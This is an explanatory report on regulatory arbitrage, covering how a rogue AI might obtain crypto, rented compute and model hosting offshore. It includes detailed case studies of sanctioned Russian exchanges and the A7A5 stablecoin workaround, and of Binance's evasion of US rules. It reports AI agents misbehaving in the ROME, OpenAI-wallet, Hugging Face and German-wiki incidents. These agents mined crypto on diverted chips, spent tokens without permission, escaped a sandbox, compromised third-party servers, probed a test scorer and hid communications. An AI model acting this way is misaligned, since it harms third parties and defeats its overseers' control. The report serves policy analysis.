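# Regulatory arbitrage through offshore exchanges, decentralized GPU markets and foreign model hosts

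## What regulatory arbitrage is and what a rogue AI would need to buy

Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity, or changing its legal form, so that a rule no longer applies to it or nobody enforces the rule. Shipowners do this when they register a vessel in a country with lighter rules, and companies do it when they book their profits where taxes are low. It is especially easy for internet services, since a customer can switch to a foreign provider without leaving home. A crypto exchange, a firm that rents out AI chips or a website that stores AI models can serve people in a country where it has no office or licence.

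US export controls, for example, restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese customer can rent time on the same chips from a cloud provider (a company that rents out computers over the internet). To counter this, two members of Congress introduced a bill in June 2026 that would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Department of Commerce. One of them, Josh Gottheimer, complained that adversaries "dodge our export controls by simply renting what they can't buy", according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

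A government that wanted to act after an incident with a rogue AI would face the same problem. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside its developer's control and sustains itself on resources it obtains. The government could restrict the resources such a system runs on, but suppliers elsewhere could keep selling them unless other states agreed to the same restrictions.

### Avoidance, evasion and the ground between them

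Some arbitrage is lawful. An exchange that finds a country's licence too expensive can avoid the rule by turning away every customer there, which may be what the lawmakers wanted. If the exchange tells the regulator that it has left but keeps serving those customers, it is evading the rule, which is illegal. A trader who ships restricted chips under false papers is also evading the law.

Much conduct falls between legal avoidance and illegal evasion. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) apply an existing term, "avoision", to conduct that complies with the letter of the law, runs against its purpose, and leaves the firm better off than compliance would. One of their examples is Japan's practice of killing about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research in the international whaling rules.

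Yew and colleagues focus mainly on the European Union's AI Act, which gives firms a financial reason to choose this middle ground. Estimates put the cost of bringing some AI systems into line with the Act as high as €400,000, so firms have a reason to escape the requirements. Penalties of up to €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue give them a stronger reason not to break the requirements openly. Moving abroad does not always free a firm from the Act, which also covers foreign providers if people in the EU use what their systems produce. That makes it an extraterritorial rule, one that a state applies to conduct abroad, usually through goods, money or market access that it controls. They still think there is room for arbitrage, but they concede that they found little documented avoision of such a new law, and they argue largely from precedents in other fields.

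The remedy depends on the category. A state can answer evasion by better enforcing its existing law, but to answer avoision it must rewrite the law or extend its reach. A rogue AI fits these categories poorly because it holds no licence and no court can fine it. A restriction would have to bind the companies that might supply the AI, and how much it achieves would depend on whether those companies comply, move or cheat.

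### Displacement and the leakage rate

Displacement occurs when suppressed activity reappears at another provider, in another place or in another form, as when police action closed the Russian crypto exchange Garantex in 2025 and a new exchange took over its customers. The leakage rate measures how much of it reappears:

*leakage rate = activity that reappears elsewhere ÷ activity that the restriction suppressed*

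When a crackdown removes activity from a country, the leakage rate is the share that reappears abroad. Suppose a crackdown removes 100 units and 60 of them reappear abroad at a price 25 percent higher. The leakage rate is 0.6, and customers who used to pay $100 for 100 units now pay $75 for 60.

Whether that counts as success depends on who the remaining customers are. The people who give up are probably those who cared least about the service or could least afford the new price, while the determined ones follow it abroad. The loss of 40 units may satisfy a regulator who wants to shrink the market, but a regulator who fears a single dangerous buyer will want to know whether that buyer is still being served, which can't be determined from an average.

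The rate is also harder to measure than to define, because measuring it requires an estimate of what would have happened without the crackdown. Suppose foreign providers grew from 50 units to 130 in the year after it. Growth of 80 units suggests a rate of 0.8. But if those providers would have reached 70 units anyway, the crackdown caused only 60 of the 80, and the rate is 0.6 again. The result also depends on timing, since a count after one month might find 20 displaced units where a count after a year finds 60. Hidden activity makes the measured rate too low, because customers who have moved to obscure providers look just like customers who have stopped.

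According to the futility argument, an activity that one country restricts will continue elsewhere, at a leakage rate close to 1. The restriction would then burden the people who obey it and leave the danger in place, so the country should reject it.

### Money, computing and a place for the weights

An AI system can act only while a computer is running it. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) that would cover their own expenses. It starts from the observation that an agent cannot persist without computing and energy. A rogue AI that could no longer use its developer's machines would need money it can spend, computing it can rent, and somewhere to store and run its weights, the trained numbers that make up the model.

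Crypto is the obvious form for the money to take, because a bank account requires a named holder with identity documents, while a crypto wallet requires only a secret key, which a program can hold as easily as a person. As Axios noted in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), digital money gives agents a way into the economy. *The Agent Economy* proposes a system in which owners of AI chips would list their machines and prices on a blockchain, and agents would use crypto they had earned to pay them, without a human's bank card. The system is meant for ordinary commerce, but it would suit a rogue AI just as well. The matching restriction is a control on payments, which requires exchanges and other intermediaries to identify their customers and refuse suspect funds.

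*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that on June 26, 2026, an OpenAI research model needed to pay fees to test a crypto trading app. After failing to get free tokens, it spent tokens without permission from a wallet that already held some. The tokens belonged to a test network and had little real value. The episode suggests that an agent short of funds may take someone else's, though it doesn't suggest that an agent can earn enough to support itself.

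Computing power is the larger need. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fills about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has 640, so the model needs at least two such servers to run at a useful speed. Few individuals own such equipment, but many companies rent it out. A government could therefore require anyone who rents out AI chips to establish who each customer is before serving them, as banks have had to do for decades under know-your-customer (KYC) rules. A rogue AI could pass the check only with a forged or stolen identity or a human accomplice. Getting any of these would take money or effort and add a way to be caught.

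The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* disputes several premises behind the case for KYC: that some transactions carry an unusual risk of crime, that other remedies are inadequate, that knowing the customer leads to timely enforcement, and that the provider will not gather or misuse more information than the purpose requires. Cato, a libertarian think tank, expects calls for KYC in AI to multiply. It argues that regulators and laboratories could not tell risky cybersecurity work from routine work, and that nobody has properly tried heavier penalties, better-funded enforcement or better security first. It accepts such checks in narrow areas, such as early access to the most advanced systems. However, its example is a company that buys access to a laboratory's model. Risky transactions may be easier to identify in chip rental, since a provider can count the chips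 a customer rents without asking what they are for. A customer could still split an order among several providers, so a threshold on the number of chips would work only if providers or the state pooled their records.

A rogue AI would have to copy a closed model's weights from the developer's servers. Anyone may download and run an open-weight model, so the AI could skip that step. This is why limits on open weights have been proposed. They would either stop developers from publishing the most capable models or restrict model hosts, the services that store weights for download or run models for paying users.

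All these controls work only if the rogue AI pays for its computing, so theft would get around them. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a working example, though one with human criminals behind it. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and the operators of an attack tool sent it their full instructions. The tool runs on other people's models while the owners pay for the computing. Its instructions allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval, including installing crypto-mining software on victims' machines. The decoy logged more than 127,000 outside requests during the monitoring period, most of them probes or attempts with stolen keys. An identity check at the point of rental doesn't stop this kind of theft, because the thief never becomes a customer. The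 thief also doesn't need to find a lenient country, so this is a computer security problem rather than arbitrage.

### What the agents in the recent incidents ran on

Two incidents with AI agents in training or under test have made these restrictions a current issue. According to the accounts published so far, the agents used their developers' own systems in both incidents and third parties' systems in one. Neither account describes agents renting computing power.

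The older incident concerns ROME, an agent that a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was training. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged traffic from the training servers. The researchers first suspected an outside intruder or a configuration error, but found that the alarms coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. It had diverted AI chips reserved for training to mining cryptocurrency, and had opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. None of its tasks required either. The researchers regard the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. They published the paper in December 2025, although Axios did not report the incident until March 2026. The case attracts attention because mining produces money, but the agent mined on chips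 that its developers were paying for and could switch off.

The intrusion into Hugging Face, the largest public host of AI models, was far more serious. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, with some safeguards off, in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. Agents escaped and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. Investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and counted roughly 1,200 agents that had found a way to communicate with one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators concluded in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

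OpenAI's technical report gives the fullest list of the infrastructure. The agents worked from OpenAI's own research environment, used login credentials that their owners had left exposed on the internet, and ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also used a customer's account on an unnamed storage service. In an update to its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) listed four such accounts, each on a different outside service, as well as free public web tools. On two of those services, the agents only read data.

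The closest thing to rented computing in the incident was an application on Modal, a cloud company, that an agent took over and used as a launchpad. One of Modal's customers, not the agent, had rented the space and had left the application open to anyone on the internet. Modal told ITWeb that its own platform remained intact. This account comes mostly from the companies involved, since METR did not set out to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report.

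In a third case, also involving OpenAI, the source of the computing capacity is less certain. The company's agents used DSEWiki, a German wiki, as a message board, which OpenAI confirmed only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, researchers traced 98.5 percent of the suspected edits to addresses at Microsoft's cloud service Azure. Azure rents to the public, so the addresses alone don't rule out capacity rented outside OpenAI. But the researchers also found account names and traffic that pointed to OpenAI, so the company's own capacity is the likelier source.

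None of these agents was a rogue AI in the full sense, because none sustained itself on resources it had obtained. OpenAI could end all training and use of the main model behind the Hugging Face intrusion on July 25 because it controlled the machines. Congress first took up this kind of developer control. PYMNTS reported in *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* (2026) that a House member introduced a bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so.

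Pressure to regulate AI has grown since. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an exit poll at the November midterms said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists proposals from compulsory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence. The law firm thinks Congress may restrict chip exports sooner, though divided government makes the outcome uncertain. A kill switch requirement would suit incidents like those of ROME and Hugging Face, in which the developer could still shut the system down. Controls on payments, chip rental and open weights are for an AI system that has already left its developer's machines. The best evidence for that case comes from people and companies that have moved their business out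 of a regulator's reach.

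## Suex, Garantex and the exchanges that replaced them

Crypto exchanges that serve Russia have a long record of regulatory arbitrage. Between 2021 and 2026, the United States and its allies acted against a series of them, at first with sanctions and later with police seizures. US sanctions freeze any property an exchange has within American reach and forbid Americans to deal with the exchange. Foreign companies that keep dealing with it also risk penalties, so the sanctions work as an extraterritorial rule.

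Crypto payments leave a public record on a blockchain, so outsiders can estimate how much business an exchange lost or kept. Most estimates come from Chainalysis, Elliptic, Crystal and TRM Labs, which sell tracing services to banks, exchanges and governments and so have a commercial interest in the danger looking large.

### Suex and Chatex

On September 21, 2021, Suex became the first crypto exchange under US sanctions. Its owners had registered it in the Czech Republic but ran it from Russia. TRM Labs' *Behind Suex.io* reports that new customers needed an introduction from a trusted intermediary and that the smallest deal was $10,000. They completed their transactions in person at Suex's offices, where they could turn crypto into cash.

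Suex was a nested exchange, one that operates through accounts at a larger exchange instead of holding its customers' coins itself. A customer sent coins to a deposit address that the larger exchange had assigned to Suex, and Suex then traded them from its account there. The larger exchange had no direct relationship with the customer. According to CoinDesk's *Binance ‘De-Platforms’ Russian OTC Firm Suex That Was Sanctioned by US* (2021), all but two of the 25 addresses on the US sanctions list were deposit addresses of this kind, most of them apparently at Binance and Huobi. Binance said it had closed the accounts earlier that year, and Huobi declined to comment.

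Estimates of the criminal share of this traffic vary widely. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Robust Actions to Counter Ransomware* (2021) put the illicit share at over 40 percent of Suex's known transactions. Chainalysis counted $481 million in bitcoin since 2018, of which more than $160 million, about a third, came from ransomware gangs, scammers and other illicit sources, according to The Record's *US Treasury sanctions cryptocurrency exchange linked to ransomware operations*. Crystal told CoinDesk that it rated $155 million out of roughly $930 million, about a sixth, as high risk. The counts cover different coins and addresses, and the Treasury's announcement does not explain its method, but by all three estimates most of Suex's recorded traffic had no proven link to crime.

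Chatex, an exchange that ran on the messaging app Telegram, shared a co-founder with Suex and traded through it. The U.S. Treasury sanctioned Chatex in November 2021, along with three companies that had set up its infrastructure. More than half of Chatex's known transactions led to illicit or high-risk activity, according to the Treasury's *Treasury Continues to Counter Ransomware as Part of Whole-of-Government Effort*. "High-risk" includes transfers to poorly supervised exchanges, so this share is not comparable with the 40 percent for Suex. Estonia revoked the licence of one of the three companies, and Latvia suspended another, which its Ministry of Finance described as a shell company.

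Chatex collapsed within a day. Its co-founder Vladislav Bulochnikov said in CoinDesk's *Chatex Users Ask US Treasury to Release Crypto Frozen by Sanctions* (2021) that its American and European suppliers cut it off within hours. BitGo, which stored some of the customers' coins, froze them. Chatex also lost its identity-checking service and its Google email accounts, and it laid off almost all its staff the next day. Each of these suppliers was a chokepoint, an intermediary the business could not easily do without.

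The sanctions also hurt ordinary customers. The Treasury had listed only 30 blockchain addresses, but Chatex froze everything it held on its lawyers' advice, and its 370,000 registered users could not withdraw their money. One user with $3,000 in savings there said a sanctions official was "shocked" to hear that Chatex had any legitimate users.

It is harder to tell where the customers went next. They had plenty of choice. TRM Labs' *The First Crypto War* (2023) classed 95 percent of Russian exchanges as high risk, a label based partly on how little an exchange checks its customers' identity. One of those exchanges, Garantex, worked from the same Moscow skyscraper as Suex and Chatex.

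### Garantex grows under sanctions

Garantex exchanged roubles for crypto, especially stablecoins, which are tokens whose value follows a currency such as the dollar. Its founders registered it in Estonia in 2019 but ran most of it from Moscow. Estonia withdrew its licence in February 2022 after the Estonian financial intelligence unit found serious gaps in its anti-money-laundering controls and links to wallets that criminals used. Garantex kept serving customers without the licence.

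The US sanctions followed on April 5, 2022. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russia-Based Hydra, World’s Largest Darknet Market* linked over $100 million of Garantex's transactions to criminals and to darknet markets, hidden websites that sell drugs and stolen data. That was a far smaller share of transactions than at Suex. TRM Labs put Garantex's volume at $7.76 billion for the year to February 2022, and $100 million is little more than 1 percent of that year's volume.

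Garantex's inflows then more than doubled. They averaged $620.8 million a month in the four months to April 2022 and $1.3 billion a month from then until October, according to Chainalysis figures reported in Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions’ Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds*. TRM Labs found similar growth, to $18.36 billion for the year from February 2022. Chainalysis attributes the growth to Garantex and most of its users being in Russia, where the government did not enforce US sanctions.

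Garantex might have grown even faster without the sanctions, so its growth does not prove that they had no effect. Russia had invaded Ukraine less than six weeks before the Treasury acted, and Western governments had responded by cutting major Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging system for international payments. Russians who could no longer send money abroad through a bank had a new reason to use an exchange.

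The Treasury sanctioned Hydra, the largest darknet market, on the same day in 2022 as Garantex. German police shut down Hydra's servers that day, and its inflows fell to zero. In August of that year, the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that mixes many users' coins together to make them hard to trace. Its inflows fell by 68 percent over the next 30 days, although its code kept running and anyone could still use it. Most of Garantex's users weren't worried about US sanctions, but many of Tornado Cash's users presumably were, because they lived in countries where the sanctions mattered to them or wanted to spend their coins at exchanges that obeyed the sanctions.

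Some trade moved elsewhere when Hydra closed. Other darknet markets then expanded, and many of them kept dealing with Garantex, according to TRM Labs' *Garantex, Grinex, and the A7A5 Token*.

Chainalysis estimated that cybercriminal administrators who had used the sanctioned laundering services earned $750,000 less on average than they otherwise would have, while fraud shops earned nearly $5,000 more. Both figures compare criminals' income with a model's prediction, so they depend on how accurate that prediction is.

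Garantex also had to work harder to reach the market outside Russia. American exchanges block transfers to and from the known addresses of sanctioned businesses. US prosecutors allege that Garantex moved its working funds to new addresses every day, so any list of its addresses was soon out of date. The indictment dates Garantex's redesign of its operations to 2023, according to Axios' *U.S. seizes Russian crypto exchange popular with cybercriminals* (2025). If the allegation is true, American companies unknowingly kept trading with Garantex.

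In March 2024 the Treasury extended its sanctions to Russian companies that had built blockchain services for the country's financial sector or enabled crypto payments there (U.S. Treasury, 2024). Garantex remained open for another year.

### The seizure of March 2025

In late February 2025 the European Union sanctioned Garantex because of its close association with Russian banks already under EU sanctions. It was the first crypto exchange on the EU's list, according to ICIJ's *EU sanctions Russian crypto exchange Garantex* (2025). A week later Tether, which issues the dollar stablecoin USDT and can block tokens in individual wallets, froze the wallets on Garantex that held its tokens. They held more than 2.5 billion roubles, or about $28 million. On March 5 Garantex told users it was suspending all services, including withdrawals.

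The police operation became public the next day. The US Secret Service seized three of Garantex's web domains, while German and Finnish police took the servers. Investigators had earlier copies of the servers, including customer and accounting databases, according to the US Justice Department's *Garantex Cryptocurrency Exchange Disrupted in International Operation*. The department also charged two of the people who ran Garantex, Aleksej Besciokov and Aleksandr Mira Serda. Indian police reportedly arrested Besciokov soon afterwards, according to the law firm Willkie (2025).

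The frozen $28 million was a small sum for Garantex, which would have taken in that much within 16 hours at the rate Chainalysis measured in 2022. Yet Garantex stopped paying its customers after the freeze, before the authorities announced the seizure. It probably could not promise withdrawals in a token whose issuer might block its next wallet too. The seizure then took away the website and machines that Garantex would have needed to reopen under its own name. Garantex had kept servers in Germany and Finland, where police cooperated with Washington, and those servers had stayed online for almost three years under sanctions alone.

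Three published totals for Garantex's business cover different periods. The Justice Department counts at least $96 billion from April 2019 to the seizure. TRM Labs' *Grinex Emerges as Likely Garantex Rebrand* gives over $100 billion, probably for Garantex's whole life, which would roughly match the Justice Department's total. The sentence giving that figure also mentions the sanctions of April 2022, so it could be read as covering only the period after them, but that would require almost $3 billion a month, more than twice the inflows that Chainalysis measured in 2022. A third figure, about $60 billion, covers only the 35 months under sanctions and averages about $1.7 billion a month.

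These totals can't be directly subtracted. Subtracting $60 billion from $96 billion would leave $36 billion for the three years before the sanctions. But at TRM Labs' figure of $7.76 billion for the last full year before the war, three years would total only $23 billion, and Garantex was presumably smaller when it started. The figures conflict possibly because some counts include both incoming and outgoing transfers while others include only incoming ones. Whichever count is right, Garantex did more business under sanctions than before them.

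TRM Labs also says that Garantex accounted for 82 percent of all crypto volume linked to sanctioned entities worldwide, but elsewhere on the same page it says that 82 percent of Garantex's own volume involved such entities. The worldwide share is more plausible, but it shows little about crime because once an exchange is under sanctions, this kind of count can include every trade on it, even a Russian saver's purchase of dollars.

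### How the A7A5 stablecoin carried balances across

Kyrgyz government records show that Grinex, the exchange that replaced Garantex, was registered on December 23, 2024, ten weeks before the police seizure. Old Vector, the company that issued the rouble stablecoin A7A5, was also registered in Kyrgyzstan, on December 13. A third venture, the exchange Meer, set up its web address on December 9 and used the same trading screen as other exchanges in the network.

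Garantex's managers may have known enforcement was coming, as TRM Labs infers from the timing, but they had good reason to prepare a substitute even without a warning. The exchange had already lost its licence and spent almost three years under US sanctions.

A7A5 came from the A7 network, a Russian business that settles payments across borders. Its owners are Ilan Shor, a Moldovan oligarch, and Promsvyazbank, a Russian state bank, and both were already under sanctions. As TRM Labs and RUSI's *The Shadow Crypto Economy Feeding Russia’s War Machine* describe it, the transfer from Garantex to Grinex worked as follows:

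1. Old Vector issued tokens that were each supposed to be worth one rouble, reportedly backed by rouble deposits at Promsvyazbank.
2. Garantex's managers met Shor's representatives and arranged for the token to trade on Garantex.
3. From January 2025 Garantex moved funds from its own wallets into A7A5. Tether had not issued these tokens and could not freeze them.
4. After Tether's freeze and the seizure in March, Grinex announced an agreement to take on Garantex's clients. It credited them with A7A5 equal to the balances they had lost access to.
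5. The customers could trade or redeem the tokens on Grinex. On connected platforms, holders of A7A5 could also swap it for USDT and use that to pay people abroad.

The coins remained frozen. Customers received a new claim in place of the old one, which was worth its face value only if someone had supplied the roubles to back it. Published accounts of the scheme do not establish who bore that cost.

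A7A5 protected customers' savings inside the network better than their payments to the outside world. The token is useful inside Russia and on a few friendly exchanges, but a supplier in Asia is more likely to want dollars. Money leaving the network therefore often ends up in USDT, which Tether can freeze, as it did at Garantex.

### Grinex after the seizure

Within days, Telegram channels close to Garantex were promoting Grinex as a new platform with familiar functions. Its interface looked almost the same as Garantex's, and it said it might hire former Garantex staff. Displacement was very fast when measured by how long customers went without a service.

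The amount of business that moved is much less clear. The British government said that the infrastructure behind A7A5 had moved $9.3 billion in four months (The Hacker News, 2025). At $1.7 billion a month, Garantex would have handled about $7 billion in the same time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a leakage rate of about 1.3, although by definition the rate cannot exceed 1. The figures are not directly comparable, because token transfers count the same rouble each time it changes hands, and the A7 network also settles trade payments that may never have gone through Garantex. The same caution applies to the larger total of about $93.3 billion in A7A5 transactions cited by RUSI, a British defence research institute.

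RUSI judges that Grinex was smaller than Garantex and mostly served Russian users and services close to Russia, whereas Garantex was a hub with a broad reach. That implies a leakage rate below 1 for Grinex alone. But other exchanges also gained. Meer's trading surged in the months after the seizure. Many former Garantex users moved to Rapira, another exchange with ties to Russia, and its volume rose in both March and April 2025. Users also moved to a service called Aifory.

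ABCeX, which is linked to Garantex's co-founder Sergey Mendeleev, shows how easy it is to overstate displacement. Its volume rose in March 2025 but fell again in April. It had handled similar amounts in November 2024, before reports of legal action against one or more of its senior figures, so the March rise may have been partly a recovery. TRM Labs reports the direction of these changes but gives no amounts in its text, so ABCeX's volume cannot be added to Grinex's share to calculate an overall leakage rate.

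The United States sanctioned Grinex on August 14, 2025, five months after the seizure. It also renewed its sanctions on Garantex and sanctioned three executives and six companies in Russia and Kyrgyzstan, according to The Record's *US updates sanctions on Russian cryptocurrency exchange Garantex*. Britain sanctioned a Kyrgyz bank, Grinex, Old Vector, two other companies and three people on August 20, according to Mayer Brown's *Russia Ukraine Sanctions Update* (2025).

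The American sanctions also covered Exved, a payment agent that Mendeleev co-owned. Exved lets a Russian importer pay for foreign goods without sending money abroad through a bank. The importer pays roubles to an agent in Russia, and a separate offshore company pays the foreign supplier in crypto or local currency. The contracts and invoices don't mention Russia or crypto. The Treasury treated the exchange as one part of a network, and sanctioned the token's issuer, Exved and the A7 companies together to target the parts that could support the next replacement exchange.

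Grinex stayed open for another eight months, but without monthly volume figures there is no way to tell how much business it lost because of the sanctions. It suspended all operations on April 16, 2026, after a theft of about 1 billion roubles ($13.7 million), according to ThaiCERT's *Crypto Platform Grinex Shuts Down After $13.7 Million Breach* (2026). Grinex suggested that Western intelligence agencies might have been involved. Chainalysis doubted this because the stolen coins did not move as it would expect in a state operation.

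The stolen sum was about half of what Tether had frozen at Garantex. Either Grinex had very little money in reserve or the theft gave its owners a reason to close an exchange they no longer wanted to run, and its announcement does not make clear which. Sanctions may have contributed by making it harder for Grinex to raise money or buy good security, but no evidence has emerged that they did. The timing of the closure is not enough to show that sanctions caused it.

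### What state protection contributed

Russian tolerance did not save Chatex, which also worked from Moscow. It collapsed within a day because it depended on Western companies for storage, email and identity checks. Garantex was better placed to survive because it had already lost its European licence when the sanctions came, controlled its own wallets, and had a large home market of people who wanted to turn roubles into dollar tokens.

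Moscow helped Garantex mainly by leaving it alone. Russia had sought to ban crypto entirely before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but once its banks lost access to Western payment systems, it had a strong interest in exchanges that could replace those systems. RUSI describes crypto as a payment channel that the Russian state tolerates and in some cases helps to run. It notes that the United States linked services connected to Garantex's infrastructure to payments for KB Vostok, a Russian drone maker.

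Russian authorities raided the flat of Garantex co-founder Stanislav Drugalev over criminals' use of the exchange. US prosecutors allege that Garantex misled Russian police about an account that belonged to Mira Serda, while handing over identifying information on other accounts. TRM Labs says Russian officials often use raids to gain control of profitable businesses. That may explain the raid on Drugalev's flat, but this has not been established.

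The Russian state played a larger part in the replacement. A7A5, a rouble token, needed roubles in a bank to back it, and the state-owned Promsvyazbank reportedly held them. A private exchange under sanctions would have struggled to get that service from an ordinary bank. In this respect A7A5 was more a payment system backed by a state bank than a hidden criminal workaround, and police cannot seize that bank's deposits in Moscow.

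Kyrgyzstan, which supplied the legal address, introduced licences for crypto businesses in a law of January 2022 and had issued 126 by October 2024. TRM Labs puts the volume of all licensed providers at $4.2 billion for the first seven months of 2024, or $600 million a month. The British figure for the A7A5 infrastructure a year later was nearly four times that monthly rate. After the sanctions of August 2025, Kyrgyzstan's president, Sadyr Japarov, appealed to the American and British governments not to politicise the economy. Estonia and Latvia, by contrast, had acted immediately against the companies behind Chatex, in coordination with the United States.

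Neither state could protect an exchange beyond its own borders. Russia could not stop Tether from freezing tokens, keep German and Finnish police away from the servers, or prevent an arrest in India. It also evidently did not keep Grinex open after the theft, although 1 billion roubles would have been trivial for the state. Moscow may have considered Grinex replaceable, since other exchanges and the A7A5 stablecoin were still available.

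Governments that cannot close an exchange in Moscow or Bishkek can still pressure the foreign companies that trade with it. In August 2026 Binance said it would block transactions with several other platforms, and Finance Magnates' *Binance Blocks HTX and EXMO. Sixteen Platforms Cut Off Amid Sanctions Push* put the total at sixteen. HTX, formerly Huobi, had apparently hosted some of Suex's deposit addresses five years earlier. Binance warned it might hold later transfers for review and restrict the wallets involved. If large exchanges enforce such blocks, customers of a blacklisted platform can still trade there but will find it harder to spend their coins elsewhere.

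In May and October 2026, Britain took further measures against exchanges serving Russia. Japan added Garantex to its sanctions list in October, 19 months after the seizure and too late to take any business from it, though the listing may still affect coins left in its old wallets. The international exchange KuCoin left Russia the same month. Its exit closes one route to the world market, but some of its customers there may move to Rapira or another local exchange with looser customer checks.

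## Binance and the limits of operating offshore

Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, moved its base repeatedly and operated without licences in many of the countries it served. But unlike Garantex, most of whose customers were in Russia, it could not do without the American market, because it earned much of its income from Americans. In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty in a US court and agreed to pay $4.3 billion.

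### From Shanghai to no headquarters

Changpeng Zhao, a Canadian citizen, launched Binance in Shanghai in July 2017. That September, Chinese authorities banned public sales of new crypto tokens and told the country's exchanges to close, and Binance left for Japan. In March 2018 Japan's financial regulator warned it for serving residents without registration, and Binance announced a move to Malta. Malta's regulator said in February 2020 that it had not authorised the company, and Zhao maintained that Binance had no headquarters. Its main company was registered in the Cayman Islands, according to A&O Shearman's *Historic Penalties For Cryptocurrency Exchange’s AML-Related Violations* (2023).

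The moves made little difference to customers, who used the same website wherever the staff worked. By 2022 Binance handled an estimated 60 percent of spot trading (purchases and sales for immediate delivery) on centralised exchanges, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2023). FinCEN is the US Treasury bureau that enforces anti-money-laundering law.

For years, a new customer could open a Binance account with only an email address. Binance began asking everyone for identification in August 2021 but let existing users trade without it until May 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*. A rogue AI could therefore have opened an account in those years without a false identity.

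### How Binance kept its American customers

US law applied to Binance regardless of where it had its office. A foreign company that transmits money and does a substantial part of its business in the United States must register with FinCEN within 180 days of starting. Binance's deadline was January 10, 2018. It never registered, although it had more than a million American users and over 100 staff in the country.

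For its first two years, Binance did nothing to keep Americans off its main site. In 2019 it announced it would block them and launched Binance.US, a smaller, registered exchange for Americans. Visitors with an American internet address could still enter the main site by declaring they were not American. Binance accepted these declarations until January 2021, even when its own records contradicted them.

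It took more trouble over its largest customers. American members of its VIP programme at times brought in 15 to 20 percent of all its transaction fees, and in October 2020 one of them accounted for 12 percent of all trading on the site. FinCEN describes two ways of keeping them:

- If a customer had already submitted American documents, staff asked privately for new ones that showed an offshore company. They started with the 22 most active.
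- If Binance knew a customer was American only from its internet address, staff encouraged it to use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country.

Binance's compliance chief at the time wrote that "on the surface we cannot be seen to have US users". In late 2020 a senior manager had the country code for American customers changed from "U.S." to "UNKWN" in the internal database.

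One Binance customer, a subsidiary of a well-known American trading firm, engaged in regulatory arbitrage with the exchange's help. Binance had marked it as American in its records since January 2018. The customer moved its trading to a Cayman Islands company in 2019 and to one in the British Virgin Islands in 2021, but Americans still owned the business and helped develop its trading strategies.

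Binance admitted the central facts in its plea agreement, including its failure to register and the plan to move VIP customers to offshore companies. It neither admitted nor denied the parts of FinCEN's account that were not in the agreement.

### The settlement and the monitors

The $4.3 billion consists of a $2.5 billion forfeiture and a $1.8 billion criminal fine. FinCEN imposed a separate penalty of $3.4 billion, and the Treasury's sanctions office settled for $968,618,825, according to Kelley Drye's *Treasury Department Announces Largest Settlement in History and Severe Penalties Against Binance*. Adding these sums would overstate what Binance paid, because the Justice Department agreed to credit about $1.8 billion towards the other agencies' settlements.

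The U.S. Department of Justice put Binance's profit from American users at over $1.6 billion between August 2017 and October 2022. The criminal penalty was about 2.7 times that amount. A company that saw less than a 37 percent chance of paying such a penalty would still have expected to profit, even before counting the market share it gained.

The threat did not deter OKX, an exchange based in the Seychelles, which pleaded guilty in February 2025 to a similar offence and agreed to pay more than $504 million. Even after Binance's plea, OKX let brokers trade for unnamed customers until early 2024.

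Zhao stepped down and agreed to a $50 million personal fine. He also accepted a ban on managing Binance, lasting three years from the appointment of a monitor, according to Blockworks' *Here are the details of Binance and Changpeng Zhao’s plea deal*. A monitor is an outside firm that checks whether a company keeps its promises to the authorities. Binance had to accept a monitor for three years under its settlement with the Justice Department and another for five years under its settlement with FinCEN, which also required it to leave the United States completely.

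In May 2024 the Justice Department chose the consultancy Forensic Risk Alliance to monitor Binance until 2027, and FinCEN chose the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell to monitor it until 2029. But Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Binance was discussing an early end to the first monitorship with the Justice Department. A month later President Trump pardoned Zhao, who had served a four-month prison sentence in 2024. The pardon did not cover the company, but it showed that American pressure on an offshore business can weaken when the government changes, even if the business still needs the American market.

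### Why Binance settled and Garantex did not

Binance had more to lose because its large American customers included market makers, firms that constantly offer to buy and sell so that others can trade quickly. Without them, the exchange would have become less attractive to customers in other countries too.

Binance also needed dollars, whereas Garantex dealt mainly in roubles. Binance offered a dollar stablecoin with an American financial institution, and $23 billion of it was in circulation in November 2022. Merit Peak, a company that handled large private trades for Binance, told a customer that it could not trade against dollars on the site because of the legal risk. Later records showed Merit Peak settling dollar trades through its own account at an American institution.

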